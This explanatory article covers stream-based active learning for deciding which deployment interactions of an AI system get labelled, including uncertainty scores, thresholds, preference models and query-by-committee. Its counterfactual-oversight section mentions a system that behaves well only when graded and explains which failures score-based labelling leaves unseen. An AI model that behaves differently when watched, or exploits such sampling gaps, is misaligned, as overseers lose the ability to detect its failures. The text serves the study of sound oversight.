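# Stream-based active learning for choosing which deployment interactions to label

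## What does it mean to choose interactions for labelling as they arrive?

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm picks the examples it will learn from, to reduce the number of labels it needs. A label is a judgement of one example, such as a rating, a correct answer, or a verdict on which of two responses is better. Labels can take a lot of work to produce. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that marking the phonemes in one minute of recorded speech can take a trained linguist nearly seven hours.

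Deployed AI systems make the shortage worse because they produce interactions much faster than anyone can judge them. An interaction here is one exchange between the system and a user or task, from a single reply to a whole agent episode. Suppose a system handles 100,000 interactions a day, and 200 of them are bad in some way its operator would want to know about. The operator doesn't know in advance which 200, and can pay for only 1,000 labels (the label budget). With stream-based selection, the operator decides which 1% to label one interaction at a time, without seeing the later ones.

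### The protocol

Each round runs as follows.

1. An interaction arrives.
2. The system responds, just as it would if nobody were ever going to check.
3. A program computes a selection score, a number that estimates how useful a label on this interaction would be. The score may rest on the model's own uncertainty, on disagreement among several models, on the change that a label would make to the model, or on novelty.
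4. The program turns the score into a decision. It can make a query (a request for a label) whenever the score passes a threshold. Or it can toss a biased coin whose chance of coming up "query", the query probability, rises with the score.
5. After a query, a person or an expensive grader supplies the label and training updates the model. Without one, the interaction goes by and nobody learns whether the response was any good.

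The model that learns from the labels can be the deployed system itself or a separate model that grades the system's responses.

Labels also tend to come late. Research on data streams commonly assumes that a label is available as soon as it is requested. In *Active learning for data streams*, Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023) call this assumption unrealistic for many practical applications and warn that delay can lead to redundant queries. Suppose a new bug causes 500 nearly identical failures in one morning and the graders return their verdicts in the evening. Because the model learns nothing in between, the last failure scores as high as the first, and half the day's labelling budget goes to one bug.

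### Streams, pools and invented inputs

In pool-based selection, the program scores every unlabelled case in a stored collection, ranks them and sends the best ones for labelling. A stream can't be ranked this way. Cacciarelli and Kulahci compare selecting from a stream to the secretary problem, in which a manager interviews applicants in turn and must hire or reject each on the spot. A mildly suspicious interaction at nine in the morning may or may not belong among the day's top 1,000, depending on tens of thousands of others that haven't happened yet.

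Because operators keep logs, they can often rank a day's interactions together instead of deciding on each one as it arrives. Window-based selection does roughly this. The program collects a fixed-size chunk of the stream, has the best few interactions labelled, and moves on to the next chunk. Deciding one at a time makes sense when the chance to get a label expires, for instance because the user who could have compared two replies has closed the tab. Settles notes that it also suits devices with little memory or processing power.

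An algorithm can also invent the inputs it wants labelled, which is called membership query synthesis. Baum and Lang tried this in 1992 with a neural network for handwritten characters. According to Settles, many of the images the network generated were hybrids of characters that meant nothing to the human graders. Synthesis has worked better where the label comes from an experiment. A "robot scientist" that designed and ran its own tests on yeast mutants cut the cost of materials 100-fold compared with random experiments. Stream-based selection avoids meaningless invented inputs because it chooses only from inputs that actually arrive, but this also means it can't get labels for any others.

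### What counts as success

An operator may care only about the final model. The natural measurement is then a learning curve, which plots accuracy on fresh cases against the number of labels collected. It doesn't count errors made while the labels are being collected. In an example from Settles, a classifier learning to tell posts about baseball from posts about hockey reached 81% accuracy after 30 labels chosen for uncertainty, and 73% after 30 chosen at random.

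A deployed system makes its errors on real users, so an operator who cares about those errors has to try to keep the total numbers of both mistakes and queries small over the whole stream. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey, counts a mistake whenever the prediction differs from the true label, even if nobody asked for that label. Hanneke and Yang study the tradeoff between the two totals in *Toward a General Theory of Online Selective Sampling* (2021). Querying every time requires a label for every interaction, but a system that never queries goes on making the same mistakes.

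Because the query comes after the response, a label can improve only later interactions, not the one it belongs to. The same label is therefore more useful at the start of a long deployment than on the day before the model is retired. Researchers can compute the total number of mistakes directly only in an experiment where they have all the labels, because mistakes in unlabelled interactions otherwise go undetected.

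### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula

Many chatbot requests have no single correct answer to use as a label, so graders instead make a preference comparison, recording which of two responses to the same prompt is better. In *Efficient feedback*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a reason for choosing comparisons over absolute scores. Standards should rise as a system improves, so a scoring scale would need constant readjustment, whereas graders can keep asking which response is better.

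A reward model is a model trained on such labels to predict how people would judge a response. It reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects these numbers to comparisons:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the idea to Zermelo in 1929 and say Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. The model gives each contestant a positive strength γ, and A beats B with probability γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). If r is the logarithm of γ, this becomes the formula above. When the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. If A's reward is higher by 1, 2 or 3, the chance is 73%, 88% or 95% respectively.

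Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded verdicts likely, by minimising −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all the comparisons. The penalty for a comparison is 0.13 if the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. A reward of −3 therefore doesn't mean that a response was bad, and an operator cannot tell from comparisons alone whether either response was acceptable. The formula also ranks all responses in one consistent order. Fang and colleagues point out that if graders prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences.

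When the labels are comparisons, a system can still be judged by counting its queries, but regret replaces the count of mistakes. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) analyse a system that picks two responses in each round and decides whether to ask an expert which is better. Its regret is the total, over all rounds, of how far both responses fell short of the best one available. To show how scarce this kind of label is, they note that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback.

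### Why a model may be unsure

A reward model can put the chance that A beats B at 50% for different reasons. Suppose a user asks for a short condolence message, A is plain, B is warm, and half of all graders prefer each. A thousand more labels would only confirm the split. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the labels. *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as the uncertainty that would remain even if you knew the true distribution perfectly. It is common with preferences because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, reasonable annotators may disagree.

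Now suppose the user asks about the dose of a veterinary drug that appears nowhere in the reward model's training data. Any vet would immediately pick A, but the model gives 50% because it lacks data. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a few labels could remove it, so the label budget is better used on drug doses than on condolences.

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is not clear-cut, either in definition or in measurement. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, but not which. One school of thought holds that the model's epistemic uncertainty is maximal because the two remaining hypotheses disagree completely, while another holds that it is close to zero because only two hypotheses remain. The paper also cites experiments in which estimates of epistemic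 and aleatoric uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so a selection score meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty may order interactions much as an aleatoric estimate would.

More data from the same source does not always remove epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026) proves this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training cases come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In another region, a single hidden bit determines every label. One label from that second region reveals the bit, which no number of labels from the first region can do.

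In a noisy version of the construction, the informative region supplies a small fraction η of the cases. Young shows that n ordinary draws then give essentially no benefit unless η is at least about 1/n. If 1,000 of a day's 100,000 interactions are labelled at random, the kinds of input at risk of being missed are those with fewer than roughly 100 arrivals a day. Selection could help with these if the score recognised them. If η is zero, no selection from the stream can help, and someone has to bring in a case from outside it.

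### Random choice and the guarantee it carries

Any selection score has to beat a random baseline that labels each interaction with probability 1%, whatever it contains. That comes to about 1,000 labels a day. On average they include 2 of the day's 200 bad interactions, and on about 13% of days they include none. A perfect selector would label all 200 with 800 labels left over, which is a hundred times as many bad interactions as the baseline finds on average.

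Choosing interactions at random produces a labelled set that resembles the unlabelled interactions. Christiano builds on this in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The usual workflow is to collect and label data, train a system and deploy it. This can fail because the stream drifts away from the training data over time, or because the training data contain accidental patterns that don't hold in deployment. Under counterfactual oversight, the system acts first. A random draw then determines whether the interaction gets a label, and training continues on the labelled interactions. The oversight is called counterfactual because the system in effect learns to do what an evaluator would rate highly if the interaction were drawn for labelling.

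Let Z = 1 if an interaction gets a label and Z = 0 if it doesn't. If a random draw that the system cannot predict determines Z, then Z is independent of the interaction and the response, and both have the same distribution given Z = 1 as given Z = 0. The share of bad interactions among the labelled ones is then an unbiased estimate of the share among all of them. Thirty days of random labelling would find about 60 bad interactions in 30,000, for an estimated rate of 0.2%, give or take 0.03 percentage points. The system also cannot behave well only when it is being graded, because nothing distinguishes the graded interactions at the time it acts.

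This guarantee applies to averages. At these rates, a failure that occurs once in a million interactions would reach the labelled set about once in 1,000 days. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, adds that a system built with current techniques might perform very badly while adjusting to a change in the stream. Christiano expects the full scheme to be overkill in most cases, and would settle for a less demanding one where it requires too many resources.

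*Efficient feedback* is about the cost of feedback. A database of questions with model answers can train many systems, but ratings of one system's answers apply only to that system, and it needs new ratings as its answers change. Christiano calls this an especially important obstacle to counterfactual oversight. One proposed remedy is to focus human attention on the cases most likely to be informative instead of drawing cases at random. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also starts from the premise that preference labels are expensive and some pairs of responses matter more than others.

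Christiano gives the idea two sentences, which don't return to the guarantee that the idea undoes. When a score decides which interactions get labelled, Z depends on the interaction, and the labelled set differs from the rest by design. Suppose a selector uses all 1,000 labels on the highest-scoring interactions and finds 60 bad ones, thirty times the number from random selection. We can't tell from those 60 whether the system fails 200 or 2,000 times a day, because nobody has looked at any low-scoring interactions. A kind of failure that always scores low will stay undetected however long the process runs. Importance weights, which count each label in inverse proportion to its query probability, can correct the estimate only if every interaction had some chance of being labelled, and a fixed threshold gives most of them none.

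## How can a model's own uncertainty decide, and where should the threshold lie?

The simplest selection score is the model's uncertainty about its answer. Researchers call selection by this score uncertainty sampling, and it adds almost no computation because most models already compute probabilities. An operator still has to choose how to measure uncertainty and how high it must be to justify paying for a label.

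### Three measures of doubt

Suppose a grading model classifies a support chatbot's replies as correct, incomplete or wrong, and gives one reply probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%.

- Least confidence is one minus the highest probability: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest: 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. A small margin means a lot of doubt, because a slight shift in the probabilities would change the verdict.
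- Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the verdicts: 0.50 + 0.53 + 0.33 = 1.36 bits. It would be 0 if one verdict had all the probability, and 1.58 if all three had equal shares.

A second reply might have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Its least-confidence score is again 0.5. Its margin rises to 0.25, which makes it less doubtful than the first reply, but its entropy rises to 1.5 bits, which makes it more doubtful. The two scores disagree because the margin depends only on the two most likely verdicts, while entropy also includes the third. Cacciarelli and Kulahci describe the margin as the most widely used uncertainty score for classifiers.

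All three scores rank cases identically when there are only two possible answers, because each score then depends on how far the higher probability is above 50%. Preference comparisons have two possible answers, so an operator can find the most doubtful pairs by picking those with the smallest reward gaps.

### What to use for a language model

A language model that writes free text doesn't come with a short list of verdicts and their probabilities, so operators use substitutes.

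One measure of uncertainty is the probability that the model gives to each token, a word or piece of a word, as it writes. If the whole answer is "yes" or "no", the probability of that token works as the score. Longer answers are harder to score because multiplying the token probabilities penalises length. For example, twenty tokens at 95% each come to 36%. The probability is also split among different wordings of the same answer, so "Payment is due on Friday" and "You have until Friday to pay" each get only part of it.

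An operator can avoid the wording problem by asking the same question ten times and counting how many answers agree in meaning. If seven answers are Friday and three are Monday, the operator can treat this as a 70/30 split and compute any of the scores above. This method requires ten answers for every interaction, and it fails when a model repeats the same mistake every time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, which covers a system at TikTok where a model labels videos alongside people. They considered replacing human labellers in the vote with a second or third model, but decided against it because the extra models mostly repeated the first one's label.

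The substitute that takes the least compute is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This adds only a few tokens and works even when the provider hides the token probabilities. The number may not match how often the model is right, so the operator has to check it against labels. For example, about nine in ten of the answers given with 90% confidence should be correct. A badly calibrated number can still rank interactions usefully, but a threshold of 80% then no longer corresponds to a one-in-five chance of error. None of these substitutes identifies errors the model makes with high confidence, so finding those requires other methods.

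### Why ambiguous cases absorb the budget

Uncertainty sampling doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so the veterinary drug question and the condolence message can get the same score. A few labels lower the drug question's score, but no number of labels lowers the condolence message's, so cases like it fill more of the top of the ranking as training goes on. If 2,000 of a day's 100,000 interactions are like the condolence message, they can use up a daily budget of 1,000 labels without improving the model.

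Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Reasoning Router*, provide some evidence about where doubtful cases come from. Their system at Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, checks whether a photo meets eleven rules for a product's main image. Six are simple checks, such as whether a person is visible, and five need judgement, such as whether the product is the main focus of the scene. The researchers compared human labels with the answers of two versions of a language model, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. On the judgement rules, both versions disagreed with the human label in 6% to 17% of photos, depending on the rule. On the simple rules, there were no photos where both disagreed with it.

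Some of these failures may be noise in the labels. In one borderline photo, a fireplace mantel blends into the room, and Lyu and colleagues note that human reviewers sometimes disagree about such images. They still count the human label as the truth, because Wayfair does so in production. The cases a model is uncertain about are therefore often the ones people label least reliably. More reliable labels take more work. For subjective questions, TikTok's manual process has two people label each video and brings in a third when they disagree.

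Labels on ambiguous cases can still show the operator that a rule needs rewriting, for example when reviewers keep disagreeing about whether a mantel is the main focus. Lyu and colleagues use reviewed cases for this purpose. But an operator trying to improve the model would want a score that ignores doubt caused by an ambiguous rule. One way to build such a score is to compare several models.

### A fixed threshold or a weighted coin

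An operator can query whenever the margin falls below a fixed threshold, or toss a biased coin. For the coin, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni, in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear-Threshold Algorithms*, propose a query probability of

b / (b + |margin|),

where b is a positive number that the operator chooses.

They analyse the rule for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of the total gives the answer, and its size is the margin, which here has no upper limit. The classifier learns by the Perceptron method, which changes the weights only when a label reveals a mistake. It then adds the input to the weights or subtracts it from them, depending on the correct answer.

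The table compares the coin at b = 0.5 with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Size of margin | Fixed threshold of 0.5 | Query probability with b = 0.5 | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | always query | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | always query | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2 | never query | 0.20 | 5 |
| 10 | never query | 0.05 | 21 |

Only the coin gives every interaction a nonzero chance of being labeled, which importance weights require. The model's weights all start at zero, so the first margin is zero and the first query is certain. Margins tend to grow as the model's weights do, so queries tend to become less frequent over time.

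#### The guarantee

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a limit on the expected number of mistakes. The limit applies when every input is scaled to length 1 and some set of weights, also of length 1, would classify the entire stream correctly, with every case at least γ from the boundary. With b = 0.5, the classifier then makes at most 1/γ² mistakes on average. If γ is 0.1, that is 100 mistakes, whether the stream contains ten thousand interactions or ten million. The count includes mistakes on interactions that nobody labels. The ordinary Perceptron, which sees every label, has the same limit.

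This holds even though the program skips most mistakes with large margins, because the classifier learns more from the ones the program does query. The classifier can make only a limited total amount of progress towards the ideal weights. A queried mistake with margin m uses up at least b + m of that total, and the chance of querying it is b / (b + m). Multiplying the two shows that each mistake uses up at least b on average, whatever its margin, so the expected number of mistakes can't exceed the total divided by b.

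The proof holds regardless of where the interactions come from or what order they arrive in. An adversary could even choose them, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the result of the current coin toss.

If no weights classify everything correctly, the limit has a second part:

expected mistakes ≤ (2b + 1)/(2b) · L/γ + (2b + 1)²/(8b) · 1/γ².

Here L is the expected total amount by which cases fall short of the distance γ under the comparison weights, counting only the rounds in which the classifier updates. The best b given by the formula rises with noise. With γ = 0.1, it is 0.5 at L = 0 and 1.5 at L = 20. This increase in b raises the chance of querying a case with a margin of 2 from 20% to 43%. The best b therefore leads to more queries on noisy data, even though each label is less informative. The operator would need to know L in advance to choose b this way.

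A low labeling budget weakens the guarantee. Querying a case with a margin of 2 only once in a hundred times requires a b of about 0.02, which raises the noise-free limit from 100 mistakes to 676. The theorem also puts no useful cap on the number of labels, which depends on the margins encountered. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues list such a cap as an open problem in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification* (2006), the journal version of their paper.

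#### The coin on real text

The journal version also reports tests on 40,000 Reuters news stories. The task was to decide whether a story belonged to a given topic, repeated for each of the 50 most common topics. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues compared the margin rule with querying at random at the same overall rate. They tried seven rates between 29% and 72%, and the margin rule did better at all of them, though its advantage was smaller at higher rates. With b set to 0.5, the rule queried 43.8% of the labels. All of these rates are far above the 1% budget in the running example.

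The number of labels needed depended heavily on the learning method. To reach a score of 0.65 on the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, the Perceptron needed about 60% of the labels. A version that also tracks correlations among the inputs it has learned from needed about 9%. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues suggest that this version achieves larger margins but say they have no clear explanation. They also tested a version that adjusts b automatically. It has a good guarantee without advance knowledge of the noise, but it needed about 74% of the labels to reach the same score.

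### Where the best threshold lies

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a result about a given rule, while Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026), in *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, look for the best rule. To make the problem solvable, they assume a linear classifier, very high-dimensional Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs, and two classes that a straight boundary can separate perfectly, so there is no label noise.

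In each round, the program either asks an expert for the label or lets the classifier answer. The cost to minimise is

number of mistakes + Δ × number of queries,

where Δ is the price of a label relative to a mistake. At Δ = 0.2, five labels cost as much as one mistake. A query here replaces the classifier's answer, so an interaction that goes to the expert can't add a mistake. This fits a clinic where a doctor takes over the doubtful scans. A chatbot that replies first and gets its grade later is different, because a query can't undo the reply.

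#### Minimising the running cost

The rule that minimises the cost of the current round is to query when the classifier's chance of error is at least Δ. At Δ = 0.2, the program requests a label whenever that chance is at least 20%. If Δ is above 0.5, it never queries, because even a random guess has a lower expected cost than a label.

Errors are most likely near the boundary, so the rule amounts to querying everything within a band around it. The band should narrow as the classifier improves. For the learning method that Cui and colleagues mainly study, its width eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time since the start. The total number of labels then grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length. With any fixed threshold, the number grows in direct proportion to the length, because the program keeps requesting labels inside a band where the classifier is already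 mostly accurate.

The saving depends on how the classifier learns. Reward models usually train on the logistic loss, the −log σ penalty of the Bradley–Terry formula. Cui and colleagues conjecture, with support from simulations, that the cost under this loss grows as the two-thirds power of the stream's length. A stream ten times as long would then cost about 4.6 times as much.

Minimising the cost of each round separately leaves out the later mistakes that a label prevents. Cui and colleagues therefore used numerical optimisation to search for the best sequence of thresholds over a whole stream. The best sequences they found also query near the boundary, but more often early on, when a label can improve the most future interactions. These sequences cost less than minimising each round separately, and the gap widens as labels get more expensive. The search could have missed a better sequence,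 because the problem has many local optima.

#### Minimising the final error

If only the finished classifier matters and the operator has a fixed number of labels, the rules with the lowest final error among those compared label interactions at a moderate distance from the boundary and skip those closest to it and farthest from it. Far from the boundary, the classifier is nearly always right, and a correct answer leads to no update. Close to it, mistakes are common, but this learning method makes updates in proportion to the margin, so a mistake at the boundary barely changes the classifier. The advantage of these rules was largest when labels were scarcest.

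The argument for skipping the closest cases depends partly on the learning method. The Perceptron changes its weights by the same amount after every mistake on inputs of equal length, so a smaller margin doesn't make the update smaller. Still, Cui and colleagues cite several studies of pool-based selection that also found that the cases nearest the boundary were a poor choice.

For a chatbot whose replies are graded after they are sent, this result weakens the usual advice to label the most uncertain cases. In the running-cost model, the closest cases are worth querying because the expert prevents a likely error. A label that arrives after the reply can't prevent an error in it, so the only benefit is what the model learns from the label.

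#### Tests on chest X-rays

An operator can't compute the ideal band in practice, because its width depends on how closely the classifier already matches the true boundary. Cui and colleagues replace it with a threshold of K/t, where K is a constant. They tested this rule on 5,763 chest X-rays for pneumonia and 7,132 for Covid-19, each reduced to 40 by 40 pixels. They compared it with methods including random querying, querying with probability b / (b + |margin|), and a threshold that halves after every run of correct predictions. The K/t rule did comparatively well in every setting they tried. The paper plots its gains over random querying, both here and in the simulations, but doesn't quantify them.

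The comparison also makes all the rules that need tuning look better than they would in practice. For each one, Cui and colleagues tried 50 settings and kept the one with the lowest final cost. A hospital couldn't do this, since computing the cost requires the correct label for every scan. Their theory gives a value of K that needs no tuning, but with that value the rule queried too often on the X-rays and did poorly. One possible reason is that the formula describes very long streams, and 5,763 images amount to fewer than four per pixel.

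For a neural network with two hidden neurons, Cui and colleagues found that the inputs worth querying barely overlapped with those whose output lay close to the boundary. It was still right to query when the chance of error was at least Δ, but that chance could no longer be determined from the network's final output.

### Keeping to a budget when the stream changes

Cui and colleagues assume a stream that never changes. Under that assumption, the best rules are all deterministic, so randomness seems to have no role. But deployed systems face drift, a change over time in the interactions that arrive or in their correct labels. Cacciarelli and Kulahci warn that drift can alter the scale of the scores, so a threshold that suited last month's scores may be far off.

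Suppose an operator can label 1,000 interactions a day and sets a confidence threshold that selects that many out of 100,000. A product launch then brings in unfamiliar questions, so 8,000 interactions a day fall below the threshold and the daily labeling budget runs out in three hours. After retraining, the model is more confident about everything, so only 50 interactions a day fall below the threshold and most of the budget goes unused.

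For active learning on changing streams, Žliobaitė and colleagues adjust the threshold as the model's scores change. Their program queries when the model's highest probability is below the threshold. It lowers the threshold by a small percentage after each query and raises it by the same percentage after each interaction it lets pass. It also keeps a running estimate of how many labels it has recently requested, and blocks further queries when the budget is used up. With equal steps up and down, the threshold on its own would settle where the program queries about half of all interactions, so on a 1% budget the query rate is limited mainly by the block. One fix is to use unequal steps. If the threshold drops by 1% after a query and rises by 0.01% otherwise, the query rate settles close to 1%.

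A moving threshold keeps the labelling rate steady but can still miss a change in the correct labels. Suppose a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, but its chatbot still says 30 with 99% confidence. No threshold on uncertainty will select these replies. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore multiply the threshold by a random number with an average of 1, drawn anew for each interaction. If the confidence threshold is 0.6 and the random number has a standard deviation of 0.25, a reply with 99% confidence has about a 1 in 200 chance of being selected. With 300 refund questions a day, the operator would get one or two of them labelled daily and could soon notice the error. Another version of their method reserves some labels for interactions drawn at random from the whole stream.

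Randomness means that some labels go to interactions the model already handles well. Under Cui and colleagues' assumptions, those labels are wasted. When the stream drifts, however, randomness provides information about interactions where the model's confidence is out of date.

### Two systems in production

Companies already use uncertainty to decide which cases people should see. Wayfair's router sends each photo to a fast version of a language model, a reasoning version or a human reviewer. A small neural network uses the photo and the product text to predict how likely each version is to be right and how likely both are to fail. The router sends the photo to a person if both versions will probably fail, or if neither version's predicted chance of being right is high enough.

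On 1,405 test photos, the fast version alone was right 68.0% of the time and the reasoning version 69.3%. Lyu and colleagues compared the router with a simpler rule that sends a photo to a person when both versions' stated confidence is low.

| Method | Sent to people | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning version alone | 0% | 69.3% |
| Stated-confidence threshold | 20.0% | 82.0% |
| Router | 21.7% | 82.8% |

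Every photo that a person reviews counts as correct in the accuracy figures, so even random referral would raise them. Sending a random 20% of photos to people and the rest to the reasoning version would give about 75% accuracy, roughly 7 percentage points less than with the confidence threshold. With the threshold, the models were still wrong on about 22% of the photos left to them.

The router's lead of 0.8 points over the confidence threshold is well within the margin of error, and its extra human reviews could account for all of it. It also needed 6,550 labelled photos for training, whereas the threshold needed only a smaller set for tuning. The router's clearer benefit is a 66% cut in spending on reasoning tokens, compared with 55% for the threshold. Both methods had a target of less than 20% human review on the tuning data, but the router overshot it on the test photos. At 100,000 photos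 a day, the same overshoot would mean about 1,700 unplanned reviews.

TikTok's system uses two thresholds. A model estimates the probability that a video breaks a given rule. TikTok accepts the label "violation" if the probability is above the upper threshold and "no violation" if it is below the lower one. People label the videos in between. Chen and colleagues report that this reduced human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotion, while keeping quality at least as high as with manual labelling.

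People labelling sexually suggestive content without a model's help had an F-measure of only 0.730. Chen and colleagues tested many pairs of thresholds on this category to find the one that automated the most videos without the F-measure falling below that level. That pair would have let the model label 38.2% of the videos, but the labour saving after deployment was 27%.

Uncertain cases can also go to a model that uses more computing time. Chen and colleagues built an agent that looks up earlier examples, rereads the guidelines and zooms in on parts of the video, which takes about seven times as much computing time as the basic model. On sexually suggestive content, the basic model alone was right 71.0% of the time and the agent alone 79.0%. Using the agent only where the basic model was unsure gave 82.4%. For clickbait, the same combination reached 78.4%. The models worked without human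 help, on test sets with roughly equal numbers of violations and acceptable videos. Only about 10% of the training videos were violations, so accuracy on the real stream could be quite different.

Besides using thresholds, TikTok has quality-control staff recheck a sample of the labels it accepts automatically, at the same rate as for human labels. Through these checks and appeals, it can find videos on which the model was confident but wrong.

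## What does disagreement among several models add?

A single model can be confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, show this with a neural network learning a shape made of two separate triangles. The first random examples included no points from the right-hand triangle. The network became confident that nothing on that side belonged to the shape, so when it queried points it was uncertain about, all ten rounds of queries were concentrated on the left.

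### Querying only where consistent models disagree

Cohn and colleagues propose keeping every possible version of the model that is consistent with the labels so far. The program requests a label for a new input only if two of these versions disagree about it.

Suppose a support chatbot should pass refund claims above some cutoff to a person, and a program has to learn that cutoff. Reviewers have judged that the chatbot could handle a £40 claim and that a £90 claim needed a person. Any cutoff between £40 and £90 fits both labels. All of these cutoffs leave a £20 claim to the chatbot, so the program doesn't request a label for it. The cutoffs disagree about a £65 claim, so the program requests a label, and either answer rules out half of the remaining range.

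The inputs on which consistent hypotheses disagree form the region of disagreement. *Activized Learning* (2011) explains that skipping a label outside this region loses nothing. The true rule is one of the consistent hypotheses, so any answer they all share must be correct. The program's error rate is also at most the share of inputs that fall in the region. If the region runs from £40 to £90 and contains 3% of claims, any consistent cutoff misjudges at most 3% of claims.

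This reasoning works only if every label is correct. If the reviewer had wrongly sent the £40 claim to a person, the program would have discarded every cutoff above £40, including the right one. It would then have treated the £65 claim as settled and never asked about it. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) extends the rule to noisy labels. Roughly, its algorithm tries each possible answer for the new input and skips the query only if one answer fits the earlier labels clearly worse than the other.

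Listing every version of a neural network that fits the labels is also impractical, so Cohn and colleagues approximated the full set with two networks. They trained both to fit the labelled examples, but pushed one towards classifying all other inputs as positive and the other towards classifying them as negative. They then queried inputs on which the two differed. One test was to predict whether an electrical grid was at risk of overload. With 800 examples, the error was 5.47% when all were random and 5.17% when 300 were selected. The gap was larger with 2,500 examples, where the error was 4.82% when all were random and 4.21% when 2,000 were selected.

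The rule becomes less useful as the network becomes more flexible, because some version of the network that fits the existing labels will disagree with the others about almost any input. Cohn and colleagues warn that the region of disagreement can include every input until the network has learned the task well. The rule also treats an input the same whether one hypothesis in a million disagrees about it or the hypotheses split evenly.

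### A committee in place of the full set

In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky replace the full set of hypotheses with a random sample. They train an even number of models on the same labels, then request a label for an input that half the models classify as positive and half as negative. With more models, each new label comes closer to ruling out half of the remaining hypotheses, which is one bit of information.

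Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analyse a committee of two on a stream. For each input, the algorithm draws two hypotheses at random from those that fit the labels so far, and requests a label only if their predictions differ.

In the refund example, the program draws two cutoffs between £40 and £90. For a £65 claim, each cutoff is equally likely to fall on either side, so the two disagree half the time. For a £45 claim, only a tenth of the cutoffs are low enough to send it to a person, so the chance of disagreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. For a £20 claim, the chance is zero. The query probability therefore rises with the amount of disagreement but is zero wherever all the hypotheses agree. As with a fixed threshold, importance weights can't correct for cases that are never queried, and the program won't detect drift that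 makes the agreed answer wrong.

Freund and colleagues also show why a program shouldn't just look for the most informative label. Suppose English and French claims are equally common but have separate cutoffs. A program that can invent its own inputs could ask ten questions about the English cutoff, each at the midpoint of the remaining range. Each answer would provide one full bit, the maximum possible, and the English range would shrink by a factor of 1,024, but the program would be no better at French claims. Query by committee avoids this because its inputs come from the stream. Once the English range is narrow, two cutoffs drawn at random from it almost never disagree about an arriving claim, so nearly all further queries are about French claims.

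Disagreements become rarer as the models improve. Seung and colleagues consider this a practical drawback, since the wait for the next query is inversely proportional to the error rate. The wait matters less for a deployed system, where interactions arrive anyway, but the program has to run the whole committee on each one.

Freund and colleagues use long runs of agreement to decide when to stop collecting labels. With a target error of 1% and an allowed 5% chance of missing that target, a program that has collected 100 labels stops after about 1,340 inputs in a row without a disagreement. They prove that for some kinds of classifier the error falls exponentially with the number of labels, but they too assume that labels contain no noise.

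### Scoring disagreement between probabilities

Preference labels are noisy, and reward models predict probabilities. An operator can train an ensemble (several models, or one model with several output heads) and measure how far apart the predicted probabilities are, commonly with one of two scores.

- Variance is the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their mean.
- Mutual information is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is high when the ensemble as a whole is unsure but each member is confident.

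The table gives both scores for four preference comparisons. Each prediction is the probability that graders prefer response A.

| Members' predictions | Mean | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Half 0.05, half 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.71 bits |
| Half 0.35, half 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 bits |
| Half 0.01, half 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.09 bits |

The first comparison could be between the two condolence messages. Every member predicts an even split, so the entropy is 1 bit both for the mean and for each member, and the difference is zero. The second could be between the answers about a veterinary drug, where half the members predict 0.05 and half predict 0.95. The mean is again 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the difference is 0.71 bits. Uncertainty sampling would rank the two comparisons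 equally, but only the second is worth labeling, because the label would show which half of the ensemble is wrong.

The last two rows show that the scores can rank comparisons differently. Variance is higher for the third comparison, while mutual information is higher for the fourth. A difference between 1% and 21% raises mutual information more than an equal difference near 50%.

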